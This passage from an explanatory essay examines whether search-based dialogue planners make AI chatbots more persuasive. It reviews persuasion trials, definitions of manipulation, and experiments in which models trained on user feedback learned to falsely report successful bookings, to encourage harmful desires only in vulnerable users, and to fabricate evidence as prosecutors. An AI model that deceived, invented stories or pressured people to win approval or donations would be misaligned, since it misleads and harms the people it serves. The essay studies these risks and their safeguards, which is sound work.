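| Trained to imitate people | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation plus rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Further trained against a simulated partner | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Further training plus rollouts | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Adding rollouts to the imitation system raised its score by 1.9 points against the simulated partner but only 0.5 points against people. The version with both further training and rollouts scored highest in simulation, 2.9 points above imitation alone, but did slightly worse than imitation alone against people. It averaged 8.0 points per completed deal with people, but 43% of those negotiations ended without a deal.

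The gain probably shrank because people behaved differently from the simulated partner. For the imitation system, that partner was a copy of the model used in the rollouts, so the planner could predict its replies unusually well, although it had no access to how much the partner valued each item. A flawed critic can't explain the smaller gain, because the value of the items determined the score.

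These were small neural networks from 2017, and a current language model may predict people much better. But the experiment shows why researchers can't assume that an improvement in simulation will carry over to conversations with people.

### What makes a language model persuasive without search

The largest trials of AI persuasion did not use tree search, but their results are a baseline for a planner to improve on. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

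| Change to the chatbot | Additional effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 2.29 |
| A trained model choosing between candidate replies, open models | 2.32 |
| A trained model choosing between candidate replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
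| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were generally more persuasive, but the developer's post-training could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than 3.19 points, the estimated gain from using 100 times as much computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared prompts for different persuasion strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing and presenting facts. One prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose between them as the conversation developed. The prompt to present facts worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. No other prompt, including the adaptive one, improved on the basic prompt by more than 1.37 points.

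This is a challenge for dialogue planners, because switching strategies is only useful if it works better than repeating the best one. A planner might choose better than the model did with the adaptive prompt, but to show that switching is useful, a trial would have to compare the planner with a chatbot that gives facts on every turn. The plain ChatGPT in Yu and colleagues' trial is a weaker comparison.

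Personalization also helped very little. In some conditions, the chatbot knew the person's reasons for their opinion and details such as age, education and party affiliation, but the benefit never exceeded one percentage point. A planner such as UP-NRPA, which receives a description of the user's personality, may therefore gain less with people than with simulated users whose personas largely determine their replies. The studies used different kinds of information, though, so personality could matter more than these results suggest.

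### Persuasion and accuracy

The more persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. In open models, using the trained model to choose replies reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

The false claims may have been a side effect of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to invent information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points, but the model became no more persuasive. Across the trials, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

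A planner could make the problem worse even if lying offers no special advantage, because a critic that scores only agreement doesn't penalize false claims.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

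| Human persuaders | Number | AI's additional effect on political views, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching experiment, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

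The AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of about human length and made it wait 92 seconds before replying. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits reduced the average number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

A chatbot that spends 35 seconds searching before it replies loses some of its speed advantage and has to make better choices to compensate. The experiment changed speed and message length together, so it can't isolate the effect of the delay. But the number of claims predicted persuasion well, so a slow planner might lose little persuasiveness if it could still send long, informative messages.

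For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus after the conversation and could donate any part of it. Claude Opus 4.6 used only one strategy, which was to give concrete information about what donations achieve.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who talked about a neutral topic, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Compared with the canvassers, Claude increased both the share of people who donated, by six percentage points, and the amount that donors gave.

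This result is much better evidence than Yu and colleagues' survey because people gave up money they could have kept. It also gives planning a high baseline to beat, since Claude achieved it with a fixed strategy. However, the stakes were low and participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, so it may not apply to a large donation or to someone approached by a stranger's chatbot.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave from a new £1 bonus. A planner that obtains a slightly larger donation may therefore have little influence on what the person gives later.

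People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This limits what GDP-Zero's low manipulativeness rating can show, since people wouldn't mark a partner down for false claims they believed.

### Choosing the next reply or planning several turns

The trained scorer in the 2025 trials is an alternative to tree search. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much a conversation would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest predicted effect.

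The scorer can learn that some replies help later in the conversation, even though it doesn't simulate what the person might say next. For example, it can give an opening question a high score if people who answer it tend to change their minds by the end. Its estimate assumes that the rest of the conversation will go much like those in its training data. Tree search can also account for what happens if the system chooses its later replies more carefully.

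Suppose a direct argument would usually change someone's opinion by 9 points. Asking about their concerns first would change it by 12 points if the chatbot used the answer well, but only by 6 if it ignored the answer. If chatbots in the training data used the answer well half the time and ignored it otherwise, the question has an average effect of 9 points, the same as the direct argument. If a planner will use the answer well, it should value the question at 12 points and ask it. This advantage depends on predicting a useful answer that the real person would give.

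The scorer was trained on changes in real people's opinions, whereas GDP-Zero's critic predicts success from a prompt. Choosing among 20 candidate replies is also faster than tree search, because a chatbot can write and score them all in parallel.

How much the scorer can help depends on how different the candidates are. If their true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the scores have a correlation ρ with those effects, the expected gain on one turn is roughly

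ρ × σ × m,

where m is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If σ is 1 percentage point and ρ is 0.5, choosing from 12 candidates gains about 0.8 points and choosing from 20 gains about 0.9. Generating more replies brings little extra benefit unless they differ more or the scorer becomes more accurate.

The scorer helped open models more than commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models wrote more consistent replies, which left less to choose between, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. The scorer chose only between replies written with the same persuasion strategy. A version that could switch strategies might gain more and would compete more directly with a dialogue planner.

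A developer could combine the two methods by using the trained scorer as the critic in a tree search. The planner's value estimates would then be based on human outcomes, but the search would still rely on simulated replies. The scorer might also rate those replies inaccurately if they were unlike anything in its training conversations.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these trials shows whether looking several turns ahead makes a current language model more persuasive to people than carefully choosing its next reply. The trials with search were too small or used much older systems, and the large trials of modern models didn't use multi-turn search.

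A useful trial would compare three versions of the same model. One would follow the best fixed strategy, another would use a trained scorer to choose between candidate replies, and the third would use the same scorer in a search over several turns. The last two should use the same amount of computation, and all three should send messages of similar length after the same delay. Participants should decide privately how much of a real bonus to donate.

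The confidence interval in the 2026 donation experiment implies a standard deviation of about 43 pence. To detect a difference of 5 pence with 80% power, each version would need

2 × 7.84 × 43² / 5² ≈ 1,160

people, or about 3,500 in total. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 2,888 people in their donation experiment, so this would be a large study but not an unrealistic one.

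## When planned persuasion becomes manipulation

A planner that searches for ways to get donations can find an honest appeal or a dishonest one, and if its simulated user responds equally well to both, they get the same score. In an invented example, a chatbot seeks a donation to Save the Children from the woman who gives to her local food bank and knows little about the charity. In the truthful plan, the chatbot asks what matters to her when she gives, explains accurately what the charity does with donations and suggests giving a dollar. In the guilt plan, it tells her that a clinic sent a sick child home this morning because people in her town had stopped giving, and asks whether she wants that to happen again. The chatbot made up the story about the child, but she donates a dollar under either plan.

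### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they don't agree on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers the main proposals and the counterexamples to each.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The guilt plan fits because the woman doesn't know the story is false and can't easily check it during a chat. Without the false story, the guilt trip might not fit, since she can probably tell that the chatbot is trying to make her feel bad. Critics see this as a flaw in the definition, because guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation and people usually notice them.

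In the truthful plan, the chatbot is open about its purpose, but the woman doesn't know that it tried its messages on a simulated donor first. It is hard to say whether that makes the influence hidden. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which of these matter.

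A second group of definitions concerns reasoning. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, neither plan qualifies. The guilt plan depends on the woman's reasoning, because she has to conclude that a donation would help the next child. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition covers too much, including graphic warnings about smoking. Other philosophers therefore say that manipulation corrupts reasoning instead of bypassing it. According to Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for example by making a belief false or an emotion inappropriate. The guilt plan does both, since the woman believes something untrue and feels guilty about something she didn't cause.

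Noggle sees manipulation as a kind of trickery, a view that also has critics. Nagging and emotional blackmail put pressure on people without necessarily tricking them, so some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper that also rejects the trickery view, notes that counterexamples have severely weakened the accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence or as influence that bypasses reason.

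Anne Barnhill adds to the definition that manipulation makes someone fall short of those standards in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. In the charity example, the lost dollar can't distinguish the plans, because an honest appeal also costs the woman a dollar. The difference may be the guilt she didn't deserve, or whether she would rather have given the dollar to the food bank.

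Moti Gorin's definition would count more planned persuasion as manipulation. He describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A planner whose scoring doesn't reward honesty sends accurate information only when that scores best, and would send the false story if it scored better. On a strict reading of Gorin's view, even the truthful plan is suspect, although the woman hears nothing false and can weigh the facts for herself.

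Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation draw on (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), but don't settle on one definition. A charity planner has an incentive to influence people by design, because its score rises when they agree to donate. Whether it also has intent is less obvious. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour comes from something like reasoning or planning about an objective. They add that attributing intent in this way doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers.

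One test for intent that Carroll and colleagues cite, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system took the action, had alternatives, and rated the action at least as highly as any other under its own model of the world. The third condition is difficult to check in most AI systems because nobody can read their model of the world. GDP-Zero, however, writes its predictions as ordinary text and stores a value for every act. If it sent a false story, an investigator could check the search tree to see whether an accurate appeal was available but produced fewer simulated donations. GDP-Zero doesn't fit the third condition perfectly, because it chooses the act with the most visits even if another has a higher average value.

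Such a record would show that the planner was pursuing a donation, but not that it was trying to deceive. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to pursue an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, which fairly describes a search that scores only the outcome.

### Reasons for concern

GDP-Zero's critic scores only the simulated person's answer to a request to donate, so a false story scores higher than accurate information if it gets more favourable answers. A threat can also score higher, because a simulated person who agrees only to end an unpleasant conversation still counts as a donor.

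The simulated person is also a poor check on honesty. It can't look up the charity's accounts, and the same language model that writes the false claim also writes the reply to it. The model can make false claims without being told to lie. In earlier research, GDP-Zero told a sceptical donor that none of the money would go to promotion, and TRIP's chatbot said it was a parent.

The method also works for almost any goal. Yu and colleagues call GDP-Zero "fundamentally goal-agnostic" and name scamming as a possible abuse. To turn a charity planner into a fraudulent one, someone would have to change the task description, the sample conversation, the list of acts and the critic's question, but not the search. They wouldn't need any training data, which is also why GDP-Zero is convenient for honest developers.

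A planner with a description of one person can now privately test appeals on a simulation of them, starting over many times before sending a message, which a human fundraiser can't do with a donor. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns that a model of someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could help a system find the framing most likely to overcome their resistance. UP-NRPA's search already uses a description of the simulated person, including how they tend to resist.

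The same paper describes a slower risk, in which a system shifts what a person wants and then appears to serve their wishes. A single conversation about a dollar offers little chance of that. Carroll and colleagues argue that planning over a longer period creates more opportunities for manipulation, so a companion app that plans over months would be more worrying than a charity chatbot that plans over ten turns.

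### Reasons for doubt

So far there is little evidence that search makes a chatbot more persuasive to people. The trials with human participants were too small to tell or found almost no difference, while language models persuaded people well without search. Someone who wanted to manipulate people might therefore gain more from a better model or a large supply of plausible claims than from search.

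Flawed simulated users offer some protection, because a tactic that works on a language model may fail with a person. But this protection is uneven. People in the donation and politics trials were very poor at recognising which conversations contained false claims, so a planner that exploits a simulated user's trust may also succeed with real people.

Another obstacle is that running GDP-Zero's search for thousands of people would be slower and more expensive than sending the model's first answer. The delay matters less in a text exchange, where people expect to wait and a pause may even make the sender seem human.

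GDP-Zero's search can only choose from seven acts, and none of them is lying or threatening. But the language model can still put something false in the message it writes for an allowed act. "Emotion appeal" covers both a true account of a child's life and the false story about the clinic, and "credibility appeal" covers both real and invented credentials.

### What the manipulativeness ratings show

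In Yu and colleagues' trial, people rated GDP-Zero as less manipulative than plain ChatGPT. These ratings are evidence that GDP-Zero seemed less pushy, but much weaker evidence that it manipulated people less.

But successful hidden influence would also get a low rating. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the most dangerous and effective manipulation as the kind that people don't fully notice. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that survey participants may misunderstand what a system is doing, and that a question about manipulation may itself prompt some of them to say yes.

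An example with invented numbers shows how much a low rating can tell us. Suppose that, before the trial, there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is honest, a 30% chance that it manipulates people openly and a 20% chance that it manipulates them covertly. An honest chatbot and a covert manipulator each have an 80% chance of a low rating, while an open manipulator has a 20% chance. After a low rating, the probability of covert manipulation is

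0.2 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.26.

The rating raises the probability that the chatbot is honest from 50% to 65%, which is good news overall. But it also raises the probability of covert manipulation from 20% to 26%, because it mostly rules out open manipulation.

A better test would compare the transcripts with the facts, tell participants which claims were false and how the chatbot had chosen its messages, and then ask whether they still wanted to donate. A broader study by Google DeepMind (2026) measured efficacy (how well manipulation works) separately from propensity (how readily a model attempts it). The researchers randomly assigned participants to a condition without AI or to one of two with AI, and explicitly steered the model in one of those two. They measured attitudes before and after, examined behaviour, and debriefed everyone at the end. A charity planner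 could score low on efficacy and still have a high propensity to invent stories, which a single rating from participants would hide.

### What happens when developers train for influence

The best evidence about how influence affects a model's conduct comes from training experiments. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, made even small language models significantly more persuasive. Two other experiments examined what models do to earn such rewards.

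In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt that the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful desires and liked being encouraged, so the model learned to encourage them. Both patterns appeared within a few rounds of training.

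The model could also confine this behaviour to a small minority of users. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated therapy users give good ratings to harmful advice, and described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A charity that checked a random sample of 50 conversations from such a system would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem.

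All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a few real people would reward harmful answers. They also tried optimising over up to ten steps, which is closer to what a dialogue planner does, but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too unstable over longer conversations, so this result is weak evidence about what a better method would find.

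Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, ran an experiment closer to the charity task. Small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey and had three turns to convince a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims that had no support. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

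r = μ₃ − μ₀,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and μ₃ the probability after the third turn.

With a stubborn juror who began at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the juror ended at about 0.96. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication was more common after training with a stubborn juror than with a neutral one. It also increased when the models tried to sell a house or give nutritional advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

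Across 8,800 conversations, the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final belief included logical appeals as well as misrepresentation, coercion and false information. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so honest persuasion could also have scored highly, but training increased the dishonest tactics.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors knew they were making things up. They extracted fabricated claims and asked the models whether each was true. Training made the models worse at recognising the same fabrications, even though the new ones they produced were easier to identify. The models made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor. Some of the false claims were therefore probably errors, not deliberate lies.

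Whether a model that can't recognise its own fabrications can manipulate people depends on the definition of manipulation. Some trickery accounts require a manipulator to believe that the reasons it offers are bad, so such a model may not qualify. It does qualify under Jason Hanna's proposal, which requires only that the reasons be bad in fact. The woman who donates because of a false story is equally misinformed under either definition.

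These results don't transfer directly to tree search, which chooses between messages without changing the model that writes them. Suppose a model includes a false claim in one message in ten, and the false message always scores best. If GDP-Zero chooses the best of three independent versions of an appeal, it sends a false one

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of the time. With 20 versions, the figure would be 88%. Search can therefore amplify a model's existing tendency to make things up, but only as far as the model supplies false messages to choose from. Training can make the model supply more of them, and a developer could combine the two.

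### Safeguards inside the planner

The most direct safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the score when a message breaks a rule:

v′ = v − λn,

where v is the critic's usual score, n is the number of forbidden tactics in the message and λ is the penalty for each. Wei and colleagues used 0.3 in training.

In the charity example, suppose the simulated woman's ten answers to the false story include four donations, three positive reactions and three neutral ones, for a score of 0.55. Accurate information gets two donations, four positive reactions and four neutral ones, for a score of 0.40, so the planner prefers the story. A checker then flags the story for a false claim and for pressure. Its new score is

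0.55 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.05,

while accurate information keeps its 0.40 and wins. The planner has to subtract the penalty during the search, before backpropagation. If it subtracted the penalty only at the end, the false story would keep the visits it had already received and might still win.

A penalty of this size can fail with reluctant people. If accurate information makes a man react negatively every time, it scores −0.50. If the false story would score 0.30 with him, the penalty lowers it to −0.30, which is still the higher score, so the planner sends the false story. The people most likely to receive a manipulative message are thus the ones who least want to donate. Because scores run from −1 to 1, a penalty larger than 2 would outweigh any possible gain. A developer could get the same result by discarding every message the checker flags, provided the planner has an acceptable message left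 to send.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the penalty reduced forbidden tactics by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Persuasion improved by only 27% and 26%, much less than with training for the outcome alone. When the researchers first trained the models on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, forbidden tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and persuasion improved by 31% and 49%. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. The same Qwen model applied the penalty, counted the remaining tactics and played the juror, so some of the improvement may come from prosecutors learning to use tactics it fails to detect.

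**Truth checks.** A developer can give the planner a list of approved facts about the charity and reject any claim that the list doesn't support. This would catch the story about the clinic but not a misleading selection of true facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them from flying.

Search makes a checker's mistakes more likely to matter, as it does a critic's. If a checker misses one false message in five, and its misses are independent, at least one of the planner's three false drafts will pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

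The system has to act on the falsehoods it detects, for example by rejecting the message, because making the model better at detecting them isn't enough. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors to recognise fabricated claims with almost perfect accuracy, but the prosecutors still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

A checker can penalize messages that use guilt, threats, repeated requests or attempts to make people doubt themselves. This requires difficult moral judgements, because guilt is sometimes appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if they plan to do something seriously immoral. A strict checker might also reject an honest description of a child's suffering.

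Penalties can also push a system towards subtler methods. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings. It learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect. A charity planner that can't use guilt might similarly start to flatter people or keep them talking until they give in.

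**Restricted acts.** Carroll and colleagues suggest limiting what a system can do so that it can't influence people in harmful ways. A charity could remove emotional appeals from the list of dialogue acts, though this would also exclude honest ones. Adding "accept the refusal and say goodbye", which GDP-Zero lacks, would probably do more good. But the search would rarely select that act, because the critic gives a firm refusal the lowest possible score. The developer would also need a rule outside the search that ends the conversation after a clear no. Restrictions also work only if the language model keeps to the chosen act, which it doesn't always do.

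A related approach would let the planner change some things about a person but not others. It could try to improve the woman's understanding of the charity while treating her mood as fixed, so that there would be no benefit in making her feel worse. This is difficult in practice because a simulated reply can reflect both her understanding and her mood, as when an accurate account of a famine informs her and also saddens her.

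Carroll and colleagues also discuss asking people afterwards whether they approve of how a system changed them. A planner could simulate this by telling the imagined donor which claims were false and asking whether she is still glad she gave. If only approved donations count, a false story that leads four in ten simulated women to donate, only one of whom still approves, scores 0.1. Accurate information that leads two in ten to donate, both of whom approve, scores 0.2, so the planner would choose it over the false story.

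This comes closest to scoring the person's own view of her interests, but simulated approval is another guess about what a real person would say. If the simulated donor is too forgiving, the search will exploit that too. Asking real donors a week later would be more reliable, although a system trained on their answers could learn to win approval by the same means as the booking assistant. People may also approve because the system has changed their values. The charity would also have reasons to word the question in its own favor.

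### Intent in law and a company threshold

Laws on manipulation often depend on intent, which is hard to establish for software. Carroll and colleagues note that, as of 2023, US law required intent for manipulation of financial markets, while UK law did not. Most US state and federal laws on commercial deception don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as important evidence. Carroll and colleagues also report Lauren Willis's argument that the usual test, whether a reasonable person would be misled, works poorly when a company writes each message for one person at one moment. Companies may produce so many versions that they can't monitor or later recover them.

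A planner could be easier to investigate than a system that targets advertisements, provided the company keeps its search trees. Regulators could see the alternatives it considered, the reactions it predicted and the scores it used to choose what to say. They would not have this evidence if the company stored only the messages it sent.

AI companies also set limits for their own models. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and published the current version in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

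If a model reaches the manipulation threshold in Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company requires safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model externally. It also recommends protecting the model's weights against theft, including by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it doesn't recommend stricter security. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's newest model under the framework.

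Dialogue planners matter for these assessments because they may make a model more capable. According to the framework, Google DeepMind tries to test models with suitable additional software and computation, to reflect how others are likely to use them. A thorough test for manipulation would include tree search and a trained scorer that chooses between replies.

Google DeepMind's threshold wouldn't cover the charity planner in the example. It lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm caused by people who exploit a model's abilities, and it requires the harm to be severe and large in scale. A well-meaning charity whose chatbot invents a story to get a dollar meets neither condition, even if the chatbot does this in thousands of conversations. The charity would have to prevent this itself, through what it chooses to score and which messages it refuses to send.
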